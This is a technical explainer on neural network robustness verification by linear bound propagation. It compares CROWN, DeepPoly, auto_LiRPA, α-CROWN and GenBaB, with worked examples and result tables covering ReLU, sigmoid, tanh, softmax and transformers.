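$$\min_x \,(w \cdot x + d) \;=\; w \cdot x_0 + d + \varepsilon \min_{\|v\|_p \le 1} w \cdot v \;=\; w \cdot x_0 + d - \varepsilon \|w\|_q, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1$$

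The largest value of $w \cdot v$ over the unit $\ell_p$ ball is, by definition, the dual norm of $w$, which is the $\ell_q$ norm. The smallest value is the negative of this, because the ball is symmetric.

The dual norm can be computed without an optimisation solver for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls. For an ℓ∞ ball, it is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in $w$, since the worst perturbation changes every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction. For an ℓ2 ball, it is the Euclidean length of $w$. For an ℓ1 ball, it is the largest absolute coefficient, because the worst perturbation puts the whole change into one pixel.

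On the small network, the margin's row vector is $(1, -1)$. Multiplying by the last weight matrix gives $(1, 0)$, so $x_{10}$ drops out, and the constant is 1. Let $\alpha_5$, $\alpha_6$ and $\alpha_9$ be the lower slopes of the three remaining ReLUs. All the coefficients on the way back are positive or zero, so only lower lines enter, and the recursion ends with

$$w = \alpha_9\,(\alpha_5 + \alpha_6,\; \alpha_5 - \alpha_6), \qquad d = 1$$

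The ball is centred on the origin and has radius 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, so the margin is at least

$$1 - \|w\|_1 \;=\; 1 - 2\,\alpha_9 \max(\alpha_5, \alpha_6)$$

The result depends entirely on the choice of lower slopes.

### Fast-Lin and the adaptive slope

CROWN's predecessor Fast-Lin uses the slope $u/(u-l)$ for both the upper and lower lines that bound an unstable ReLU. The matrix $D$ then doesn't depend on the signs of the coefficients, so one matrix product is enough for every output, and the upper and lower bounds differ only in their constants. On the small network, $\alpha_5$ and $\alpha_6$ are 0.5, which gives $x_7$ the bounds [−1, 3] and makes $\alpha_9$ equal to 0.75. The margin is at least 0.25, the same bound that DeepZ gives.

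CROWN keeps the upper line but chooses the lower line's slope, α, separately for each neuron. It uses the same area rule as DeepPoly, which sets α to 1 when $u \ge |l|$ and to 0 otherwise.

To measure what this gains, Zhang and colleagues took ReLU networks that the Fast-Lin group had already trained, along with the same 100 test images and randomly chosen rival classes. They skipped misclassified images. For each remaining image they looked for the largest ε at which the margin's lower bound stays positive. The slopes themselves change with ε, so no formula gives this value directly. CROWN finds it by binary search, recomputing all the bounds at each trial value. All runs used a single processor thread. The averages were:

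| Network | Norm | Fast-Lin distance | CROWN distance | Gain | Fast-Lin time | CROWN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | ℓ1 | 1.576 | 1.882 | 19% | 1.8 s | 3.5 s |
| | ℓ2 | 0.189 | 0.228 | 21% | 1.8 s | 3.8 s |
| | ℓ∞ | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 21% | 1.5 s | 3.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | ℓ1 | 0.865 | 1.091 | 26% | 13.2 s | 22.4 s |
| | ℓ2 | 0.0594 | 0.0750 | 26% | 12.6 s | 21.8 s |
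| | ℓ∞ | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 26% | 9.0 s | 16.7 s |

The gain is larger on the deeper network, which would fit with tighter bounds in early layers also tightening the later ones. CROWN took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin, probably because it can't use one matrix product for both the upper and lower bounds. On a CIFAR-10 network with over 10,000 neurons, CROWN took 49 to 72 seconds per image, depending on the norm.

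All these networks are fully connected, and the comparison covers one random rival class per image. To certify robustness against every rival, one takes the smallest distance over all of them, which can't be larger than the distance for the random one.

Zhang and colleagues also tried parabolas in place of some of the lines. For a lower bound on the output, they used a parabola below the activation function and a straight line above it. This keeps the minimisation convex, and they solved it by gradient descent. The method works directly for networks with one hidden layer. In deeper networks, the quadratic expression stops at an earlier hidden layer and has to use that layer's concrete bounds, so it loses the connection to the input. CROWN's successors have mostly used straight lines.

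### What auto_LiRPA adds

The 2018 recursion assumes that each layer feeds only the next one, but many networks have branches. In a residual network, a layer's output also skips ahead and joins a later layer. Xu and colleagues extended the method to any computational graph, meaning a network of operations without loops. Each type of operation has a rule that turns coefficients on its output into coefficients on its inputs. Starting from the output, auto_LiRPA applies these rules backwards until only the graph's inputs have non-zero coefficients.

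The order of processing matters where branches meet. A node must wait until auto_LiRPA has processed every later operation that uses its value, so that the coefficients from all the branches add up before the program chooses a line. In the small network, $x_{10}$ feeds both $x_{11}$ and $x_{12}$, and its two coefficients in the margin, 1 and −1, cancel. Suppose a program instead relaxed each use separately. It would take the lower line, 0, for the use in $x_{11}$ and the upper line, $0.5\,x_8 + 1$, for the use in $x_{12}$. With DeepPoly's lines for the other neurons, the margin's lower bound would become

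$$x_9 - 0.5\,x_8 \;=\; 0.5\,x_5 + 1.5\,x_6 \;\ge\; 0$$

That is still a correct bound, but a margin of 0 doesn't prove robustness.

The graph's varying inputs can be pixels, the network's weights or the words of a sentence. If an attacker may replace up to δ words with synonyms, the linear bound is a sum with one term per word. Xu and colleagues minimise it with a small table whose entries give the lowest sum for the first $i$ words with exactly $j$ of them replaced. Each entry is the lower of two sums, one that keeps word $i$ and one that swaps in its most harmful synonym.

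auto_LiRPA computes its bounds with ordinary PyTorch operations, so PyTorch can also differentiate them. Gradients with respect to the weights allow people to train a network for better bounds, and gradients with respect to the lower slopes allow α-CROWN to optimise those slopes.

The library offers several ways of propagating bounds. In the table, $r$ is the cost of running the network once, $D_x$ the number of inputs that may change, $D_y$ the number of outputs and $N$ the number of neurons that need bounds, including the outputs:

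| Mode | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | passes two numbers per neuron forward | $O(r)$ |
| Forward | passes two linear functions of the input forward for each neuron | $O(D_x r)$ |
| Backward (CROWN) | runs the backward recursion for every neuron | $O(N r)$ |
| Interval + backward (CROWN-IBP) | interval bounds for hidden neurons, backward recursion for the outputs | $O(D_y r)$ |
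| Forward + backward | forward bounds for hidden neurons, backward recursion for the outputs | $O(D_x r)$ when $D_x$ exceeds $D_y$ |

For an MNIST classifier, $D_x$ is 784 and $D_y$ is 10, so CROWN-IBP needs by far the least computation of the modes that compute linear bounds. However, its interval bounds on hidden neurons are often loose. This doesn't weaken the result on the small network, because the intervals already show that $x_7$ is never negative. With DeepPoly's slopes, CROWN-IBP also finds a margin of at least 1.

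Forward mode instead loses precision because it replaces each neuron with linear functions of the input before later layers have combined it with other neurons, so terms in that neuron can no longer cancel. On the small network, it bounds $x_{11}$ from below using $x_{10} \ge 0$ and $x_{12}$ from above using the upper line of $x_{10}$. The margin's lower bound is then −1, no better than the interval bound.

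Xu and colleagues work through another small network, with two inputs and two hidden layers. Its true output range, calculated directly, is about [−33, 18.9]. Interval mode gives [−56, 32], forward mode gives [−56, 24.3], and forward + backward mode gives [−42, 24.3].

They also compared the modes on a Transformer that classifies the sentiment of sentences, trained normally and correct on 82.0% of the test set. With one word replaced by a synonym, interval mode verified 0.6% of the test set, forward mode 60.6% and forward + backward 65.0%. With up to six replacements, the figures were 0.6%, 35.0% and 38.7%. The two modes that use linear bounds therefore verified far more than intervals did on the Transformer, but on a normally trained LSTM, an older type of language network, none of the three modes reached 1%.

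### Where CROWN and DeepPoly coincide

CROWN and DeepPoly use the same upper line, the same area rule for the lower slope and the same sign rule for choosing between the lines, and both carry every neuron's bounds back to the input. They therefore compute the same bounds at every layer. Both compute the exact bounds for the first layer, and if a layer's bounds are the same in both methods, so are its lines and the expressions for the next layer.

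LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, also call the two analyses equivalent.

The exception is a tie, when $u = |l|$, as at $x_3$ and $x_4$ in the small network. The published rules then choose different slopes:

| Paper | Slope at a tie | Resulting margin bound on the small network |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, CROWN | 1 | −1 |
| Singh and colleagues, DeepPoly | 0 | 1 |
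| Xu and colleagues, auto_LiRPA | 0 | 1 |
| LeCates and Wu, Luna | 1 | −1 |

So CROWN, as published in 2018, returns "unknown" on the DeepPoly paper's example, while the less flexible Fast-Lin proves the network robust. Xu and colleagues attribute their rule to the CROWN paper but write it with a strict inequality, which reverses the outcome when the two bounds have exactly the same size. Such ties occur in this small network because its weights are whole numbers, its hidden layers have no biases and the ball is centred on the origin. They will almost never occur in a trained network, so the difference hardly matters in practice.

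Two programs can still return different numbers for the same analysis. Luna is a C++ program that computes interval, CROWN and α-CROWN bounds. To save work, it computes interval bounds first, then computes backward bounds only for neurons that the intervals leave unstable, since a stable neuron's line is already exact. LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on 11 sets of problems from the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Both programs ran α-CROWN with the same number of optimisation steps and the same step size. On CPUs, Luna's output intervals were narrower on average for five sets, equal for four and slightly wider for two. The largest relative difference was about 10%, on a set of networks that approximate controllers. LeCates and Wu attribute such differences to implementation choices that the published algorithm doesn't specify, such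 as how to stop the bounds on hidden neurons from getting worse during optimisation.

Luna was also faster on average on every set, but much of the gap on small networks is start-up time, which is about 4.8 seconds for auto_LiRPA and 0.5 for Luna. On a set of sentence classifiers, auto_LiRPA took 5.1 seconds in total and Luna took 0.5, so the analysis itself took very little time in either program. Luna's advantage is more substantial on large networks. On a set of CIFAR-100 image classifiers, it finished 170 of 200 problems within the 300-second limit for each, while auto_LiRPA finished 100. On a graphics processor, both finished all 200, in an average of 13 seconds for Luna and 25 for auto_LiRPA.

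### Where they differ

CROWN accepts any $\ell_p$ ball with $p \ge 1$ as its input region, while the DeepPoly paper describes inputs by one interval per pixel. A user could put a box around an $\ell_2$ ball, but in 784 dimensions the corners of that box are 28 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. Even in two dimensions, the box gives a looser bound. For an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1, the dual norm gives $x_8$ in the small network an upper bound of about 1.41, compared with 2 for the surrounding box. The restriction to intervals applies to the 2019 paper but not to ERAN as a whole, which Xu and colleagues list as supporting $\ell_p$ balls too.

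The DeepPoly paper also deals with rounding errors, which the CROWN paper doesn't address. DeepPoly's floating-point version stores each coefficient as a tiny interval, rounding its lower end down and its upper end up. The coefficient's sign determines which line is safe to use, so if the interval contains 0, DeepPoly uses the neuron's concrete bounds instead. LeCates and Wu say that Luna's guarantees, like those of other leading verifiers, hold only up to rounding.

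Both methods first ran on CPUs. auto_LiRPA runs on GPUs because it is built on PyTorch, while the ETH group wrote a separate GPU program called GPUPoly. According to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, GPUPoly is as precise as DeepPoly and much faster on most networks, except those trained with PGD.

DeepPoly's first version supported convolutional layers and max pooling, while the original CROWN code accepted only fully connected networks. auto_LiRPA later extended CROWN to general network structures by deriving bounds directly from a model's existing PyTorch code. ERAN also handles general structures, but according to Xu and colleagues' comparison of tools, its users must first convert the model.

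The correctness proofs also differ. Singh and colleagues follow abstract interpretation and prove each rule separately. They show that if a set of constraints contains every value the network can produce so far, it still does after the rule for the next neuron is applied. Zhang and colleagues instead work backward from the output through the whole network and show that each replacement preserves the inequality. For general graphs, Xu and colleagues prove by induction that their algorithm visits every operation exactly once, after everything that depends on it. A new operation in auto_LiRPA therefore needs only a proof that its own rule is correct, much as in DeepPoly.

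## How are sigmoid, tanh, max pooling and attention bounded?

Back-substitution works for any activation function given one line that bounds it from below on [l, u] and one that bounds it from above. The difficulty is finding these lines with little computation.

The bounding lines have to hold at every point of the interval, and a program can't test infinitely many points. For many functions, convexity guarantees that they hold. A convex function such as $e^x$ lies below its chord, the straight line joining its end points on the interval, and above all of its tangents. A concave function lies above its chord and below its tangents.

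A function of several inputs is bounded by planes instead of lines. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) defines a linear relaxation as a pair of linear functions of all the inputs that enclose the output whenever each input stays within its bounds. It lists about forty operations for which α,β-CROWN has such a pair, including division, sine, maximum, matrix products and softmax.

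### Sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid function $1/(1 + e^{-x})$ rises from 0 to 1, and tanh rises from −1 to 1. Both are convex to the left of 0 and concave to the right, which gives them an S shape.

If the interval lies on one side of 0, DeepPoly and CROWN use the chord for one bound and a tangent for the other. DeepPoly's tangent always touches the curve at the flatter end of the interval, while CROWN allows any tangent point.

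The two methods differ more when the interval contains 0. Write $g$ for the function. DeepPoly gives both lines the same slope, the smaller of the two end slopes:

$$\lambda' = \min(g'(l), g'(u)), \qquad g(l) + \lambda'(x - l) \;\le\; g(x) \;\le\; g(u) + \lambda'(x - u)$$

An S-shaped curve is flattest at one end of such an interval. Starting from the left end, the curve therefore rises at least as fast as the lower line and never falls below it. The same argument, run backwards from the right end, shows that the curve never goes above the upper line.

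CROWN draws the upper line through the left end point so that it touches the curve at some $d \ge 0$, which means solving

$$\frac{g(d) - g(l)}{d - l} = g'(d)$$

This equation has no closed-form solution for tanh or sigmoid, so Zhang and colleagues find $d$ by binary search. If $d$ is greater than $u$, they use the chord instead. The lower line is the mirror image, running through the right end point and touching the curve at some $d \le 0$.

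For tanh on [−1, 2], the end slopes are 0.420 and 0.071, so DeepPoly uses 0.071. CROWN's upper line touches the curve at 0.46 and its lower line at −0.77. The results are:

| Method | Lower line | Upper line | Area between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | $-0.762$ | $0.964$ | 5.18 |
| DeepPoly | $0.071x - 0.691$ | $0.071x + 0.823$ | 4.54 |
| CROWN | $0.582x - 0.199$ | $0.816x + 0.055$ | 1.11 |

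DeepPoly's lines are nearly flat here, so they improve little on interval bounds. The difference matters when a later layer combines the neuron with another term that depends on $x$. For example, the true maximum of $\tanh(x) - x$ on this interval is 0.24. CROWN's upper line gives exactly that bound, while DeepPoly's gives 1.75.

However, CROWN's upper line reaches 1.69 at $x = 2$, although tanh is always below 1. For bounding $\tanh(x)$ alone, DeepPoly's upper line gives the exact maximum, 0.964. DeepPoly's rule thus keeps the lines within the concrete bounds, as the method requires, without loosening those bounds.

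So neither rule is always better, as experiments also show. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, compared the two on the first 100 MNIST test images, taking DeepPoly's results from an earlier paper with the same settings. The last column counts the images for which an attack found no counterexample, so no sound verifier should verify more images than that.

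| Network | ε | DeepPoly | CROWN | Limit from attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 6 × 100 | 0.015 | 30 | 53 | 93 |
| Sigmoid, 6 × 200 | 0.012 | 43 | 63 | 99 |
| Sigmoid, 9 × 100 | 0.015 | 38 | 49 | 92 |
| Sigmoid, convolutional | 0.014 | 30 | 65 | 97 |
| Tanh, 6 × 100 | 0.006 | 38 | 18 | 94 |
| Tanh, 6 × 200 | 0.002 | 39 | 24 | 97 |
| Tanh, 9 × 100 | 0.006 | 18 | 44 | 96 |
| Tanh, convolutional | 0.005 | 16 | 55 | 98 |

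CROWN proved more than DeepPoly on six of the eight networks, often by a wide margin, but DeepPoly proved more on two tanh networks. The two methods are therefore equivalent only for ReLU.

Curved functions add little to CROWN's running time. On a three-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, Zhang and colleagues measured 1.4 seconds per image for ReLU and about 1.8 for tanh, sigmoid and arctan. The average certified ℓ∞ distances were 0.026 for ReLU, 0.021 for sigmoid, 0.014 for arctan and 0.012 for tanh. Since each activation needs its own trained network, the smaller distances for the curved functions could come from looser linear bounds or from less robust networks.

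Finding a tangent takes a search, but checking the finished lines is much simpler. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses this simpler check to prove robustness without revealing a network's weights. The owner runs CROWN privately, then gives a cryptographic proof that the lines are valid. Checking a pair of lines over the whole interval takes only four inequalities, each at a single point. The system produced proofs for networks with more than 2.9 million parameters in five minutes, and checking a proof took ten seconds.

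### Max pooling

A max-pooling layer divides its input into small groups and outputs the largest value in each. If one input's lower bound exceeds every other input's upper bound, that input is always the maximum, and DeepPoly copies it exactly. Otherwise Singh and colleagues use

$$x_k \;\le\; \max_j x_j \;\le\; \max_j u_j$$

where $x_k$ is the input with the largest lower bound. The lower bound is a proper linear expression, but the upper bound is a constant, so back-substitution stops there and nothing can cancel any more.

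Suppose the small network had a max-pooling neuron $m = \max(x_3, x_4)$. Since $x_3 = x_1 + x_2$ and $x_4 = x_1 - x_2$, the maximum is $x_1 + |x_2|$, so $m - x_1 = |x_2|$ is at most 1. DeepPoly's rule gives only $m \le 2$, and so $m - x_1 \le 3$.

The maximum of two numbers can also be written with a ReLU, as $m = x_4 + \max(0, x_3 - x_4)$. The ReLU's input is $2x_2$, which ranges over [−2, 2], so its upper line is $x_2 + 1$. Then $m \le x_1 - x_2 + x_2 + 1 = x_1 + 1$, which gives the exact bound of 1. The maximum of a larger group needs a chain of such steps, each with its own relaxation error.

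### Products and softmax in attention

A transformer treats its input as a sequence of tokens, which may be words or square patches of an image. An attention layer computes three vectors for each token, called the query, the key and the value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives a score. Softmax turns a token's scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ into positive weights that add up to 1,

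$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

and the layer outputs the average of the value vectors with these weights. A verifier therefore has to bound products of two varying quantities, then softmax, then more products.

For a product $xy$, the standard bounds are the McCormick planes. Since $x - l_x$ and $y - l_y$ are never negative, neither is their product, and multiplying it out gives a lower bound. The two upper limits give another:

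$$xy \ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y, \qquad xy \ge u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y$$

Combining a lower limit of one factor with an upper limit of the other gives two upper planes in the same way. Any weighted average of the two lower planes is also a valid lower bound, so a verifier that keeps only one lower and one upper plane can choose the weights freely, much like the slope α of a ReLU.

The choice can matter a great deal. With both factors in [−1, 1], the first lower plane is $-x - y - 1$. At $x = y = 1$ it gives −3, although the product there is 1 and interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1. The average of the two lower planes is the constant −1, which matches the interval bound but no longer depends on $x$ or $y$.

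The gap between the first plane and the product is $(x - l_x)(y - l_y)$. Halving the width of both intervals reduces the largest gap to a quarter of its size. A dot product adds one such gap for each pair of query and key components. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose two families of adjustable bounds for these dot products, one of which uses quadratic expressions.

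Softmax can be bounded by splitting it into simpler operations. The exponential is convex, and so is $1/x$ for positive $x$, so a chord bounds each from above and a tangent bounds each from below. Multiplying the exponential by the reciprocal of the sum then gives the weight. But $e^{s_j}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and bounding them separately ignores that dependence, as with $x - x$. With two scores that each range over [−1, 1], a weight ranges from 0.12 to 0.88. Interval arithmetic on the formula gives 0.07 to 3.69, even though no weight can exceed 1.

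Dividing the numerator and denominator of the first softmax weight by $e^{s_1}$ gives $1/(1 + e^{s_2 - s_1})$. Each score now appears only once, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) similarly bounds softmax using differences between scores. Its zonotopes represent the scores with shared noise symbols, so common terms cancel exactly when the scores are subtracted.

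Exact bounds on each attention weight still omit the constraint that the weights add up to 1. Suppose the two tokens have fixed values 1 and 5, and each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Because the weights add up to 1, the attention output lies between 1.48 and 4.52. A verifier that lets the weights vary independently gets 0.72 to 5.28, which includes impossible averages below 1 and above 5.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) solves this part of the problem exactly when the bounds on the scores are known. Raising one token's score pulls the average towards that token's value. The output is therefore smallest when tokens with values below the resulting average have their highest possible scores and all other tokens have their lowest. Once the values are sorted, only the cut-off between the two groups is unknown, so there are only about $n$ combinations to try for $n$ tokens.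 The solution is exact if the scores vary independently, but in a real network they all depend on the same input, and separate bounds on each score don't capture that dependence.

Another remedy is to add the missing facts as constraints. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for zonotopes, using the fact that softmax weights sum to 1 and that the outputs of layer normalisation sum to 0. Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector by its own mean and spread, so it brings in squares, square roots and division. The table gives the size of the resulting bounds, averaged over three samples, at the smallest and largest of four values of ε:

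| Method | Smallest ε | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 63.7 | 76.6 |
| Zonotopes, no constraints | 1.10 | 4,481 |
| Zonotopes, softmax constraint only | 0.70 | 656 |
| Zonotopes, normalisation constraint only | 1.10 | 8.3 |

Without constraints, the zonotopes were far tighter than intervals for small perturbations and far looser for large ones. Three samples are too few for precise figures, but the differences are very large.

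### GenBaB

When the linear bounds are too loose, a verifier can tighten them by using branch and bound to split the input intervals into shorter ones. Most verifiers that do this split only ReLUs. The obvious place to split an unstable ReLU is 0, because it is linear on either side, whereas a curved function stays curved wherever it is split. GenBaB, by Shi and colleagues, extends α,β-CROWN to split the input range of any nonlinear function, and still uses auto_LiRPA to compute the bounds.

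α,β-CROWN first tries to prove the property without splitting. It tunes the free choices in its lines by gradient, as it does with ReLU slopes, and Shi and colleagues added adjustable lines for sine and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. If the proof fails, GenBaB picks a neuron that feeds a nonlinear function and replaces its range [l, u] by [l, p] and [p, u]. It bounds each half separately, discards the halves it can prove and splits the others again.

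The splitting point $p$ affects how much each split gains. For tanh on [−1, 2], with CROWN's lines and the best tangent wherever a piece lies on one side of 0, the total area between the lines is:

| Splitting point | Total area |
|---|---|
| no split | 1.11 |
| 0, where the curve changes from convex to concave | 0.64 |
| 0.5, the midpoint | 0.35 |
| about 0.87, the best point | 0.25 |

GenBaB computes the best points in advance for a grid of possible ranges and stores them in a lookup table. This took 49 to 112 seconds for networks with a single type of activation and about 750 seconds for LSTMs and vision transformers, but each network needs it only once.

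GenBaB also has to choose which neuron to split, and computing the full bound for every candidate would take too long. Splitting a neuron changes only the bounding lines of the functions it feeds, so GenBaB recomputes only those lines. It then reuses the neuron's linear bounds from the initial attempt for the rest of the way back to the input. An older rule for ReLU networks stops one layer earlier and ignores the remaining linear terms, which makes it faster but less accurate.

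To test these parts separately, Shi and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on adversarial examples and set ε to 1/255. They removed every image that plain CROWN could already prove or that an attack could break, kept up to 100 of the remaining images per network, and allowed 300 seconds for each. On networks with four layers of 100 neurons, the numbers proved were:

| Activation | Tuned lines, no splitting | Splits at midpoints, older choice of neuron | With GenBaB's choice of neuron | With optimised points too |
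|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GELU | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |

Choosing the right neuron to split brought most of the gain, except with GELU, where even basic splitting helped a lot. Optimising the split points added between one and eight verified images. Gains shrank on wider networks. With 500 neurons per layer, GenBaB raised the number of verified images from 16 to 24 for sigmoid and from 27 to 39 for GELU, where basic splitting did just as well.

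On the eight MNIST networks in the earlier comparison, splitting proved between zero and nine more images than tuned lines alone. Those networks were not trained for robustness, and Shi and colleagues suggest that their initial bounds were often too loose for splitting to make up for. Splitting also helped only slightly on LSTMs, which multiply sigmoid and tanh outputs together. GenBaB proved 20 and 14 of 100 images on two CIFAR-10 LSTMs, compared with 16 and 9 without splitting.

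The method also works outside image classification. In one set of 23 problems, a network proposes a plan for running power plants, and the verifier checks the plan against physical constraints that involve sines, squares and products. An attack found a counterexample for one problem. GenBaB proved the other 22, compared with 16 for α,β-CROWN without splitting.

### Which transformers have been verified?

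DeepT, an ETH Zurich verifier, was designed for transformers. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, built it on zonotopes extended to handle ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls. Shi and colleagues compared it with GenBaB on four small vision transformers for CIFAR-10, selecting images as before:

| Layers, attention heads | Images | DeepT | Tuned lines, no splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB |
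|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1, 6 | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2, 3 | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2, 6 | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

The selection excluded every image that plain CROWN could verify, so DeepT's scores don't show how it does on easier ones. Surprisingly, splitting only the ReLUs gave almost all of the improvement. Splitting the products, exponentials and divisions in attention as well added only one or two verified images per network.

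*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-transformer benchmark with two similar networks. One has two layers and the other has three. Each has three attention heads and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and classifies about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The task is to prove robustness at ε = 1/255 for 100 images per network, with 100 seconds for each image.

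The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, deliberately made these networks shallow and narrow. It also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which uses fixed averages after training and is therefore an affine operation that a verifier can treat exactly. Most language models, however, use normalisation that depends on the input.

The same competition includes much larger image-generating networks, with up to 68 million parameters and, in some cases, vision-transformer parts. Only five of their inputs vary, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, so a verifier can split the input ranges directly. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify.

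In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, bounding each softmax weight by a centre and a radius works well in the first layer, but the errors compound in later layers. To reduce them, the paper approximates each weight by a linear function around its unperturbed value, which leaves an error of order ε². Together with a selective relaxation of ReLUs, this certified 80% of cases at the second layer in one setting and 75% in another.

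One way to reach larger networks is to prove less. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) obtains exact results at the scale of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for circuits, the parts of a network that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour. It checks a fixed list of prompts one at a time and perturbs only the vector that enters the final layer, with the last normalisation step removed. The remaining computation is affine. If $u_y$ and $u_t$ are the weight vectors of the chosen token and a rival, the choice is robust exactly when

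$$\text{margin} > \varepsilon\,\|u_y - u_t\|_1$$

for every rival. This is CROWN's dual-norm formula with nothing left to relax. It proves nothing about prompts outside the list or about changes to the text itself.

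## How much is lost by keeping one lower line per neuron?

DeepPoly and CROWN keep only one of the triangle relaxation's two lower lines for each unstable ReLU, and the area rule sets that line's slope α. A better choice of slopes can recover everything lost by dropping the other line. But no choice of slopes removes the triangle relaxation's own error, which is often larger than that loss.

### Two examples where the slope matters

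In the small network from earlier, changing the slopes of $x_5$ and $x_6$ from 0 to 1 lowers the margin bound from 1 to −1, so the proof fails.

Slope 0 isn't always the right choice, though. Consider

$$y = x_5 + x_6 - x_1$$

which a neuron might compute in a network with a skip connection from the input. On the square, $y$ equals the larger of $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$, so its minimum is 0, at (0, 0). Back-substitution gives

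$$y \;\ge\; \alpha_5(x_1 + x_2) + \alpha_6(x_1 - x_2) - x_1 \;=\; (\alpha_5 + \alpha_6 - 1)\,x_1 + (\alpha_5 - \alpha_6)\,x_2$$

| $\alpha_5$, $\alpha_6$ | Lower bound on $y$ | Its minimum on the square |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | $-x_1$ | −1 |
| 1, 1 | $x_1$ | −1 |
| 1, 0 | $x_2$ | −1 |
| 0, 1 | $-x_2$ | −1 |
| ½, ½ | $0$ | 0 |

At any input, at least one of the first four bounds is non-negative, because $x_1$ and $-x_1$ can't both be negative. But a verifier that keeps one bound has to use it for the whole square, and each of these four equals −1 somewhere in the square. Slope ½ averages each neuron's two lower lines, which makes all the terms cancel.

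The area rule never selects a slope of ½, but Fast-Lin and DeepZ use it here because $u/(u-l)$ is ½ for bounds of [−2, 2]. They therefore find the exact minimum of $y$.

The best slope also depends on the quantity being bounded. The lower bound on $x_7 = x_5 + x_6$ is $-2\max(\alpha_5, \alpha_6)$, which is exact only when both slopes are 0, while the lower bound on $y = x_7 - x_1$ is exact only when both slopes are ½. A rule that sets each slope using only that neuron's pre-activation bounds can't make both lower bounds exact.

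### Tuning the slopes with α-CROWN

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treat the slopes as parameters and choose them by gradient steps. This method is now called α-CROWN. For any slopes α, CROWN produces a linear function $L(x, \alpha)$ that bounds the output from below, and α-CROWN looks for

$$\max_{\alpha \in [0,1]} \; \min_{x} \; L(x, \alpha)$$

The dual-norm formula gives the inner minimum directly, so only the slopes need a search.

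Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) describe the method as a short loop in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*. The loop starts with interval bounds and some initial slope for every unstable neuron. Each round runs the backward passes for all layers, differentiates the output bound with respect to the slopes, and moves each slope a small step in the direction that improves the bound. Any slope that is then outside [0, 1] is reset to the nearer endpoint. DeepPoly is the special case with no rounds and with slopes chosen by the area rule.

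On the small network, one gradient step is enough. With all slopes at 1, the margin's lower bound $1 - 2\alpha_9\max(\alpha_5, \alpha_6)$ is −1. Its derivative with respect to $\alpha_9$ is −2, so a gradient ascent step with step size 0.5 takes $\alpha_9$ from 1 to 0. The bound is then 1, whatever the other two slopes are, and the proof succeeds.

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so the bound is sound after every round, though stopping early can leave it loose.

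The search may also reach only a local maximum, because back-substitution multiplies the slopes of successive layers, such as $\alpha_9$ and $\alpha_5$ here, which makes the problem non-concave. LeCates and Wu saw signs of this on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where Luna and auto_LiRPA gave nearly identical output intervals when these were wide, but differed more on intervals narrower than about 1. They explain that the objective is nearly flat for the narrow intervals, so small differences in implementation lead the two programs to different local optima.

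The best slope depends on the quantity being bounded, so Luna keeps one set of slopes for the output's lower bound and another for its upper bound. Lower slopes affect upper bounds too, wherever a neuron's coefficient is negative. Luna also keeps separate slopes for the passes that bound each hidden layer. In the example, the pass for $x_7$ can use slope 0 while the pass for $y$ uses ½.

### Why the best slopes match the triangle linear program

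The triangle linear program keeps both lower lines and minimises the margin over all neuron values that satisfy the affine equations and the triangle inequalities. Its dual problem is to choose non-negative weights on the inequalities so that the weighted sum is a lower bound on the margin. Any valid weights give a correct bound, and the best weights give exactly the minimum of the original program.

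For an unstable ReLU with a positive coefficient, the weight falls on the two lower lines. If a share $1 - \alpha$ goes to $y \ge 0$ and a share $\alpha$ to $y \ge x$, their sum is

$$(1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha\,y \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\cdot 0 + \alpha\,x \qquad\text{or}\qquad y \ge \alpha x$$

So the lower slope is the share of the weight on the second line, and searching over slopes is one way to solve the dual. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed this correspondence between CROWN-type methods and the dual. Xu and colleagues conclude that the best slopes give the same output bound as the linear program when both use the same pre-activation bounds.

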